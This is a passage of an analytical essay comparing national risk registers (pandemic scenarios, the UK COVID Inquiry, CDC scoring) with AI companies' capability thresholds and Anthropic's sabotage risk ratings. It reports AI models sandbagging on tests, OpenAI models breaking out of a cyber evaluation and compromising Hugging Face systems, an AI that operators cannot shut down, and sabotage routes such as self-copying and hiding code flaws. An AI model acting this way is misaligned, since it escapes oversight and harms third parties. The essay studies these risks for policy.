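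Their main estimate is that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should now occur about once in 400 years, with a 95% range of 332 to 489 years. Over the whole period, the annual chance varied between 0.27% and 1.9%. They also estimate that environmental change, which brings people into contact with more animal diseases, could triple the annual chance of extreme epidemics in the coming decades.

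The model assumes the distribution has a power-law tail with an exponent of −0.71. Far out in the tail, an epidemic ten times as intense is therefore only about five times as rare (10^0.71 ≈ 5.1). The table converts these estimates to the register's five-year scale. Its last row extends the tail to epidemics more intense than the 1918 pandemic.

| Basis for the estimate | Chance per year | Chance over five years | UK band |
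|---|---|---|---|
| Three pandemics of any severity in a century | 3% | 14% | High |
| One severe pandemic in a century | 1% | 4.9% | Medium |
| Marani and colleagues, intensity of 1918 | 0.25% | 1.2% | Medium |
| The same, if the risk triples | 0.75% | 3.7% | Medium |
| The same at today's rate, ten times the intensity of 1918 | 0.05% | 0.24% | Low |

The last row depends almost entirely on the shape of the tail. Beard and colleagues reported that other researchers have used an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics. That distribution would make an epidemic ten times as intense as the one in 1918 practically impossible. The power law cannot hold at every intensity either, because an exponent between 0 and −1 makes the average intensity infinite, and an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. The curve must therefore bend somewhere beyond the worst epidemic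 on record, but we cannot tell where from the historical data.

### Influenza or a small outbreak

Before COVID-19, the UK's national assessments contained only two scenarios for infectious disease in people. The table's figures for 2014 to 2019 come from the Inquiry, and those in the last row come from the 2025 register.

| Edition | Pandemic: people ill | Pandemic: deaths | Emerging disease: cases | Emerging disease: deaths |
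|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Half the population | 750,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 30 million | 750,000 | 2,000–10,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 32.8 million | 820,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2025 | Half the population | 840,000 | Up to 2,000 | Up to 500 |

In the first three editions, the pandemic scenario was always influenza, and the scenario for any other new disease was a small outbreak. The death toll from COVID-19 fell between the two. It killed about 51,000 people in the UK in its first six months, according to UKHSA, which is 255 times the deaths in the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease and about 6% of the deaths in the influenza scenario.

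In 2013 the Department of Health's advisory committee on dangerous pathogens said that an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact any further. The department then based the small scenario on the 2002 and 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease. It treated that single outbreak as the worst case, although the committee had given no reason to think that the next one would be as small.

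Planners had good reasons to put influenza first. Experts across the Western world considered it the greatest threat, and the Inquiry agrees that it still is. Officials also expected a plan for influenza to work reasonably well for other diseases that spread through the air. But the Inquiry criticises planners for leaving out everything else. After SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, it considers that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable. It rejects several departments' claim that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable contemplation.

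Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. The system relied instead on general capabilities that it could adapt quickly. Her objection is serious, because every scenario takes work and no list will ever be complete. But just one more scenario, for a pandemic of something other than influenza, would have covered most of the gap.

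### The Inquiry's other criticisms

The Inquiry found five major flaws in the UK's approach to risk assessment. Assessors relied on a single scenario and gave too little thought to prevention, to how one emergency can set off others, to long-term risks and vulnerable people, and to what the country could do in response. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland largely copied the approach, so their assessments had the same flaws.

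Some of these problems distorted the scores. The influenza scenario assumed that no measures would slow the disease, while the 2019 scenario for an emerging disease assumed that contact tracing would bring it under control. Comparing the two therefore meant comparing a risk without safeguards to a residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account. The Inquiry found that the assessments did not always state such assumptions.

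The assessments may also have relied on a safeguard that didn't exist. From 2008 to 2019, they repeatedly cited a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan but never received one that covered the whole UK, and it is not satisfied that such a plan ever existed. Assessors should at least read a plan before they lower a rating because of it.

The assessments left out the harm a response can do. A government board noted in 2022 that lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, and that the assessments still contained no full analysis of such measures. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned the Cabinet Office in July 2019 that its method did not adequately capture how risks interact.

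### How much likelihood should count

The Inquiry also wants governments to give likelihood less weight. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the classified national assessment in 2021, likewise advised against using likelihood as the main way to set priorities. It argued that assessors cannot estimate likelihood with high confidence for every risk, and that impact and preparedness are a better basis for decisions. Oliver Letwin, a former minister for resilience, told the Inquiry that an event with a huge impact will still have that impact if it occurs, even if it was very unlikely.

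Officials had also used likelihood to decide which scenarios to include in the assessment. In 2014 and 2016, they excluded any scenario with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. In 2019 the cut-off was 1 in 100,000 over one or two years. Officials had to guess whether an outcome that had never happened met these precise cut-offs, because the historical record was too short to show it. The earlier cut-off is about 1 in 100,000 per year, and by the rule of three it would take 300,000 years without an event to show from the record alone that a risk was below it.

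Planners still need to consider likelihood. The 2026 register gives its top impact score to several risks, including a pandemic and a national power failure, and the government considers a pandemic much more likely than the power failure. If planners ignored likelihood, the two would deserve equal funding unless one would do more harm or the country was less prepared for it. The Academy's advice is easier to defend as a warning against neglecting a severe risk because of a weak estimate of its likelihood.

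### What has changed since COVID-19

The government has broadened the pandemic scenario but hardly changed its main numbers. The 2025 register describes a respiratory disease from an unspecified pathogen and lists variations, including a coronavirus and a sexually transmitted infection. In the scenario, half the population still falls ill, and 2.5% of those people die, the same proportion as in 2016 and 2019. The scenario's death toll has risen mainly because the population has grown.

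UKHSA has gone further by giving a coronavirus pandemic its own scenario, with 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year. This covers the kind of pandemic that earlier scenarios missed, though it closely resembles COVID-19. UKHSA also acknowledges that writing pandemic scenarios only for respiratory diseases may exaggerate their lead over other health risks. A disease that spreads by touch or through mosquitoes cannot top the ranking if its worst-case scenario is a contained outbreak.

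The UK government (2025) also told the Inquiry that panels of outside experts now challenge the assumptions behind the scores, and that the Cabinet Office is developing software to show how risks connect. Officials planned to start reviewing the method in late 2025, including how to show variations of a scenario more prominently. They and the Royal Academy of Engineering were also preparing to test an approach that considers the country's ability to respond to a wider range of scenarios.

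The UK government (2026) reported in July that it now updates its assessments continually instead of on a fixed cycle. The Inquiry had also recommended moving away from single worst-case scenarios, but the 2026 register's public matrix of likelihood and impact still shows a pandemic as a single point.

### Scoring a virus by its properties

An agency can also compare threats without estimating how often they occur. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began developing a tool for this in 2010. It covers influenza viruses that circulate in animals but not in people, so none of them has a record of causing pandemics. CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* rates each virus on "emergence", the risk that it will start to spread steadily from person to person, and on "public health impact", how much harm it would do if it did.

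In CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)*, experts score a virus from 1 to 10 on ten criteria. These cover the virus's properties, people's immunity and the available treatments, and how widely the virus infects animals. Scores of 1 to 3 mean low risk, 4 to 7 moderate and 8 to 10 high. Each criterion has written definitions of low, moderate and high to help experts score consistently.

The criteria do not count equally. Experts rank them by importance for each question, and the published weights for emergence follow from the ranking alone. With ten criteria, the one in position *k* gets the weight

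*w*ₖ = (1/10) × (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/10).

For emergence, evidence of human infection gets the most weight, 29%, followed by spread between laboratory animals, with 19%. Disease severity ranks ninth, with 2%, because a mild virus can spread as easily as a dangerous one, and the availability of treatments ranks last, with 1%. The tool multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Three viruses that CDC assessed early on scored 2.3, 5.2 and 6.6 for emergence.

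These scores rank the viruses, but a score of 6.6 does not mean a 6.6% chance of a pandemic, or a chance three times as high as for a score of 2.3. The tool specifies no period, and nobody has checked its scores against how often pandemics followed, because pandemics are too rare. In 2024 the tool rated a bird flu virus from a patient in Texas "moderate risk", although the immediate risk to the public remained low. ESWI, a European group of influenza scientists, explains that this rating compares the virus with others and does not predict a pandemic.

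Adding the scores is also misleading when every condition has to be met. Suppose a virus scores 1 on the two most important criteria and 10 on the other eight. Its total is 5.6, or "moderate", although the strongest evidence suggests that it cannot spread among people. Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps would give a low result if any one step were very unlikely, but in a weighted sum, high scores on minor criteria can make up for low scores on the most important ones.

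CDC can accept these limits because it mainly has to rank viruses by how soon they deserve attention, for example when choosing where to start work on a vaccine. A national register has to compare influenza with floods and power cuts, so a score that only compares influenza viruses with each other doesn't help. A tool that ranked AI models by their dangerous properties wouldn't help a register either, for the same reason. AI companies avoid the comparison with other hazards by tying safeguards to what a model can do in biology, whatever the probability of an attack.

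### Preparing for Disease X

CDC's tool can score only a known virus. In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases for research, to represent a pathogen that nobody had identified. Planners who use the idea ask which preparations would help against many pathogens. The UK government plans around five routes of transmission: through the air, through blood and sex, by touch, through food and water, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. For a pandemic, it lists needs such as early detection, tests and contact tracing that can expand quickly, and the ability to develop vaccines fast.

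Two British assessments disagree on whether anyone can rate Disease X, a hypothetical new disease. In June 2026, UKHSA wrote that its method was not appropriate "for an entirely hypothetical threat". It expects Disease X to behave much like one of its existing scenarios but cannot guarantee this. In July, the government's guide to the new register included Disease X in the pandemic rating of 5–25%.

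The difference comes from how each defines the event. UKHSA illustrates each scenario with a specific hazard, such as Ebola or measles, and asks how that hazard will develop. The register defines its pandemic by the consequences, mainly how many people fall ill and die, and doesn't specify the pathogen, so the likelihood of pandemics in general can also apply to one caused by a new pathogen. The rating gives no information about the particular pathogen, and it depends on the next pandemic belonging to the same class as earlier ones.

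Planning for Disease X therefore reduces the need to predict which disease will cause the next pandemic, because a laboratory that can develop tests for many diseases is useful whichever one arrives. But to decide how many such laboratories to pay for, a government still needs some idea of how often pandemics happen and how bad they might be. The guide warns that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than the 50% it assumes, so a health service built for that figure could be too small.

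### AI as a chronic risk

The register treats AI differently from an unknown pathogen. The 2025 edition lists the "use and capability" of AI among the chronic risks, which get no likelihood score. In the same edition, the government acknowledged that advances in AI also affect acute risks, which are sudden emergencies and do get a score. Its two examples, more disinformation and a less competitive economy, are far less severe than a catastrophe.

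The UK government's 2026 guide keeps AI in the chronic category but explains how AI can affect the scores of acute risks. At every update, the departments responsible for acute risks have to provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to them. For example, AI can make cyber attacks faster and allow less skilled people to carry them out.

This arrangement can hide a large contribution from AI. The likelihood bands are so wide that if AI tripled the chance of a cyber attack over two years from 6% to 18%, the attack would still be rated "high" and its published score would not change.

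Climate change is also a chronic risk, but the register gives separate scores to emergencies that climate change makes worse, such as heatwaves and floods. The register covers some AI dangers in a similar way. An AI-assisted cyber attack can count towards the cyber entries, and a pandemic that someone engineered with AI's help would at least resemble the pandemic and biological attack scenarios. But loss of control over an AI system has no acute entry of its own, so a department that thought it had become more likely would have no score to raise.

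Officials could write a scenario for loss of control as they did for Disease X, by fixing the consequences and leaving the cause open. They might specify that an AI system disables several essential services for two weeks and that its operators cannot shut it down. That would be enough to estimate the impact. The likelihood would be much harder to estimate. Officials can base a rate for an unknown pathogen on centuries of epidemics, but they have no earlier losses of control over AI on that scale to work from.

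## Can a capability threshold replace a likelihood rating?

AI developers have no record of catastrophes to work from, so many of them use a conditional rule. If a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place, no matter how likely anyone thinks the harm is. The level of ability that triggers the safeguard is called a capability threshold. For example, a company might decide that once a model can guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon, it will release the model only with filters that block such requests. The company then has to test the model, but it doesn't have to estimate how many graduates want to make a weapon.

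Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies. They add that these policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

### The thresholds of three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and was still current in mid-November. It sets four thresholds and pairs each with Anthropic's own plans and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry.

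| Threshold | What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Keep its present filters, access controls and security at least as strong |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the few hundred leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from | Extend those protections to more uses and brief policymakers on specific threats |
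| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the AI's abilities, its behaviour and how Anthropic monitors it |
| Automated research and development (R&D) | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and check all critical development work, research stronger security and test the AI's alignment |

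The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a "High" model, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still uses these two levels and covers the same three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

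Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyber attacks, AI research, misalignment and harmful manipulation, the last of which the other two policies leave out. A model reaches the first level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale.

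### Likelihood judgements in the wording

None of these definitions contains a percentage, but applying most of them requires some idea of the odds. Anthropic's first threshold covers AI that can "significantly help" people make weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A library already helps a little, so whether a model's extra help is significant depends on how much more likely it makes a successful attack. "Serious potential" is a judgement about how likely the weapon is to kill on a huge scale once someone has made it. The threshold for misaligned AI applies when sabotage is "plausible", which one assessor might take to mean 1% and another 30%.

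The need to judge likelihood is clearest in Google DeepMind's wording, which refers to expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people has the same expected harm as the certain death of 1,000 people. An assessor therefore needs a likelihood to decide whether a model has reached the capability level.

OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity comes closest to describing ability alone. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, which testers can check directly. But OpenAI still had to decide to set a threshold for cyber attacks, and Anthropic's policy has none. Anthropic removed an earlier reference to cyber operations, along with radiological and nuclear risks, in version 3.0 without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have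 concluded that these risks were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. If so, Anthropic's choice of thresholds depends on a likelihood rating it has not published.

A company also has to judge likelihood when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. At the first threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", which is a claim about a change in probability.

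Even so, it may be better to make these judgements in advance than model by model. A company that defines "significantly help" before it has a product to sell is under less pressure to choose a definition that would permit the sale.

### Testing before harm

A capability threshold is attractive mainly because a company can test for an ability before anyone is harmed. Under the Jeffreys prior, the record would have to stay free of catastrophes for about 1,250 years to justify the UK register's lowest rating, whereas testing whether a model can break into a simulated network takes hours. The test also measures the model the company is about to release, while incident records cover older, weaker ones. Nobody has to choose a reference class or decide between 0.1% and 0.01%. Nuclear regulators' fixed design rules, such as the flood rule for the Monticello plant, have a similar advantage.

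People with very different probability estimates can also agree on a threshold. Suppose the safeguard it triggers would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster. A sceptic who puts that chance at 0.1% would value the safeguard at $50 million, and someone who puts it at 20% would value it at $10 billion. If the safeguard costs $10 million, both should want it despite their disagreement. But if it is a pause in development that costs $1 billion, only the more worried person should want it, and they have to argue about probability again. Thresholds therefore remove the need for a likelihood rating mainly when the safeguards they trigger are cheap.

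Testing has its own limits. A model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and so score below a threshold it has crossed. Tests can also do damage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Capability as a stand-in for risk

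Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that a model's capability is only a proxy for its risk, which also depends on who wants to misuse it, how well its safeguards work and how prepared society is. They compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might require that a model add no more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

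"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" describes risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to evaluate reliably. It therefore recommends that a company first decide how much risk it would accept, then use that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions about particular models. If risk estimates become more reliable, the paper would give risk thresholds a more direct role.

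As a simplified example, suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic. Suppose also that 20 groups try to cause one each year, and that without AI each has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Divided equally among the groups, that limit allows the model to add five in a million to each group's chance. The threshold is then the level of ability that would raise a group's chance from one in a million to six in a million. The table shows how far the threshold moves when the assumptions change.

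| Groups trying each year | Share that safeguards cut off from the model's help | Allowed increase in a helped group's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 51 times |
| 20 | None | 6 times |
| 200 | None | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 90% | 51 times |

Even modest help from the model crosses the line if there are 200 groups, but it would take a great deal of help if there were only two. Nobody knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten, so the calculation has the same weakness as the step-by-step models of AI misuse. Its advantage is that readers can see what "significantly help" was supposed to mean. A cautious company could also set its threshold using the highest plausible number of groups. A fixed capability threshold can't measure risk, though, because the same ability is nearly ten times as dangerous if the safeguards fail, as the last row shows, or if someone publishes the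 model in a form that lets users remove them.

Governments and companies have agreed in principle to set limits on risk itself. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Raman, Madkour and colleagues propose such limits for eight types of risk, from weapons to economic disruption, in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They recommend comparing each model with a suitable base case, considering likelihood together with severity, and leaving a margin of safety for errors in both. They also argue that companies should aim for good thresholds rather than perfect ones, because companies that wait for better data could end up acting only after the harm has occurred.

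A capability threshold marks when a company should add safeguards, but not when the risk that remains after that is too high to go ahead. An intolerable-risk threshold sets that limit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to choose it. A company that sets its own limit decides how much danger to impose on people who have no say.

### The "Critical" cyber rating

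In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for the first time. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system during expert-led testing, and built working attacks on them. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had paused the model about a month earlier because it triggered safety protocols.

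The rating changed how OpenAI released the model, but OpenAI still released it. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open its advanced cyber functions in stages through Daybreak, a programme for defenders. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced that a limited set of organisations would get access first, and all paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI also gave the "Critical" rating to the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November.

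*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and stronger security than the one a Claude model first defeated in April. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Institute describes the results as a sign of rapid progress in cyber capability since April. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

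Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The Institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The Institute switched off the safeguards deliberately, because a test of ability has to measure what the model can do without them. But safeguards and defenders largely determine how likely a real attack is to succeed, so a test without them can show great ability and still give little idea of how likely a disaster is.

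### When every model passes the test

The same results show how quickly a test can stop being useful. Once the best models get full marks, a test is saturated and can no longer measure how far their abilities go. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Institute's network in all 12 attempts. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the Institute had expected its test to last "for a lot longer".

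Saturation matters most when a company wants to show that its model is still below a threshold. A low score on an easier test is good evidence of that, but a perfect score could come from a model just above the test's level or one far beyond it. The company then has to build a harder test or assume that the model has crossed the threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

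A model's failure on a test can also be less reassuring than it seems. If a model fails all 12 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. At that rate, an attacker who could try 20 times would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts may be affordable, since Thesis9 puts the computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run at about $50.

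Tests also go out of date between rounds. Anthropic originally planned a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. In 2024 it extended this to six months because frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve their methods. Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of 1.5 in three months and 2.3 in six, so the longer interval needs a wider safety margin below the threshold. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a fixed margin from its policy because the science was not mature enough to determine how wide it should be.

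Anthropic also stopped tying its thresholds to tests chosen in advance, arguing that such tests could miss new dangers or lead to too much caution. Its developers now have to argue from all the evidence that a model is below the threshold. This is sensible when models reach top scores on new tests within months, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made capability thresholds attractive.

### A threshold that may or may not have been crossed

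The automated R&D threshold shows how hard it can be to decide where to set a threshold, even with plenty of data. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and had changed it four times by July 2026. A company can meet it without any single model being able to replace its researchers, if AI has made progress twice as fast as before. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold improvement in a baseline year. Doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year.

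Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined a private version of the report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. In the example above, that factor would give a 76-fold improvement instead of an 81-fold one. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

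The uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's broader study put the current pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If the baseline is a ninefold improvement per year, that range runs from 17-fold to 729-fold per year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the question themselves.

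On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count expected progress. The rule is reasonable because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof will act late. But it makes the threshold depend on a forecast, which capability thresholds were supposed to avoid.

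### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy set a much heavier penalty for crossing a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises the main differences that Williams and Freund describe.

| | Version 2 | Version 3 |
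|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, with an exception if competitors lack similar safeguards | No general commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the industry |
| Safeguards planned in advance | Two levels beyond current abilities | The next level only |
| AI research | Two thresholds, the first at the level of a junior researcher | One threshold, for a dramatic acceleration |
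| Public reporting | Reports on particular models | Regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk but it has not yet matched them.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause.

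Later events give the incentive argument some support. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its R&D threshold while outside reviewers still disagreed about the evidence, and the declaration did not trigger an automatic pause. But Anthropic made it in a prospectus, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks regardless of its safety policy.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting high risk in a report would attract less attention than breaking a promise to pause. Other companies may weaken their commitments without adding the new reports. Some people also feel misled because Anthropic let them believe the promise was firmer than it was. But Williams and Freund argue that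 Anthropic was always unlikely to pause, and that admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise it would not follow. They also think Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, and that it should push harder for regulation if it believes companies cannot solve the problem alone.

The dispute is about expensive safeguards. Anthropic still promises filters and access controls whatever its competitors do, but its commitment to measures that could stop its business for months is now conditional. A company deciding whether to accept a loss of that size will ask how likely the disaster is, and a capability threshold doesn't measure that.

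### Deciding when to act and comparing risks

A capability threshold works well for deciding when to act. OpenAI did not need the annual probability of a catastrophic cyber attack to decide that GPT-6 Astra should have tighter limits than earlier models. Anthropic can also prepare for a threshold before its models reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company finished an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters. Its policy lists stronger testing of this kind among the measures for the R&D threshold, which the company declared met five weeks later.

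A government that has to divide a budget between AI, pandemics and floods needs to compare their risks, and it can't do that with a capability threshold. "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology describe what a model can do in two different fields. A model rated "High" for biology could be more dangerous than one rated "Critical" for cybersecurity if biological attacks would kill more people or if the safeguards against them were weaker. To place either label on a matrix next to a pandemic with a 5–25% chance in five years, officials would have to estimate the number of attackers, the strength of the safeguards and the size of the harm, all of which the company could leave out when it used a threshold.

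A model can cross a capability threshold and still pose a low risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

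## What does a company mean by "low" risk?

Anthropic publishes likelihood ratings, expressed in words, as well as capability thresholds. Since October 2025, it has rated the risk that one of its own models will help cause a catastrophe by undermining the company's work or escaping its control. No AI model has ever done this.

### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, as practice for reports that Anthropic expected to need for more capable models. The table lists the main ratings since then.

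| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The ratings do not include a percentage or a time period. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) explained that its staff did not understand the routes to disaster well enough to agree on a precise probability. That is a fair reason for not giving one, but readers have to guess what "very low" means. One reader might take it as 1 in 100 and another as 1 in 100,000. The UK register, by contrast, defines "very low" as less than 0.2% over five years.

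Without numbers, changes in risk are also hard to follow. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview higher than that from earlier models but still called it "very low", so readers can't tell whether it rose by a tenth or tenfold.

### An action that makes a catastrophe more likely

Anthropic rates the chance that a model does something that makes a later catastrophe more likely, not the chance of the catastrophe itself. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 describes eight ways a model could do this. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide a flaw in code for a future model to exploit, or copy itself to computers outside the company.

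A footnote in the April update illustrates the size of effect Anthropic has in mind with a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a "transformative global catastrophe". Because this rise is proportional, the risk it adds depends on how likely the catastrophe already was. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of committing sabotage of this kind. If the catastrophe otherwise has a 2% chance, sabotage raises it to 3%, and the model adds 1 in 10,000 to the overall risk. If the catastrophe already has a 20% chance, sabotage raises it to 30%, and the model adds 1 in 1,000. Officials comparing AI with pandemics would need this added risk, which differs tenfold between the two cases even though the chance of sabotage is the same.

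The size of the catastrophe is also left open. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It sets no general minimum for deaths or dollar losses, but for new chemical and biological weapons its benchmark is damage comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

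Anthropic has also changed the event it rates between reports, so the ratings don't all measure the same risk. In February, the event included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations, and the harm had to be "catastrophic". In April, Anthropic excluded honest mistakes and described the harm as "significantly harmful outcomes". Excluding mistakes should lower the risk, while counting lesser harms should raise it. The April update also dropped two of February's eight routes, those through other AI developers and governments, because few outsiders could use the model.

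In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects to leaving out harm that a model causes by accident. Mowshowitz argues that the events at OpenAI that led to the break-in at Hugging Face involved mostly incidental harm, including damage to OpenAI's training process. A rating that covers only misaligned actions would miss some of the ways a capable but careless system could do lasting damage.

### How the August report divides the risk

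Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the most detailed argument for a rating. It defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles that Anthropic trains the model to follow. The risk is the total catastrophic harm to expect from such computations after safeguards have done their work. Anthropic divides it into three parts:

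total risk = covered risk + risk from other routes + risk from deliberate engineering.

The "low" rating covers risk from misalignment that arises by accident in training and does harm through one of eight listed routes. It excludes deliberate engineering, in which a person or an AI system makes the model misaligned on purpose, for instance by planting harmful examples in its training data.

Anthropic then divides covered risk by type of misalignment. Some misalignment is known, because staff have seen it or have reason to expect it. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, meaning that it appears across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears in situations narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type, the risk is

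chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

SaferAI's models of cyber attacks also multiply factors, but SaferAI puts numbers on them. Anthropic mostly uses words.

| Type of misalignment | Occurrence and harm | Will safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It occurs, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to occur | Somewhat likely |
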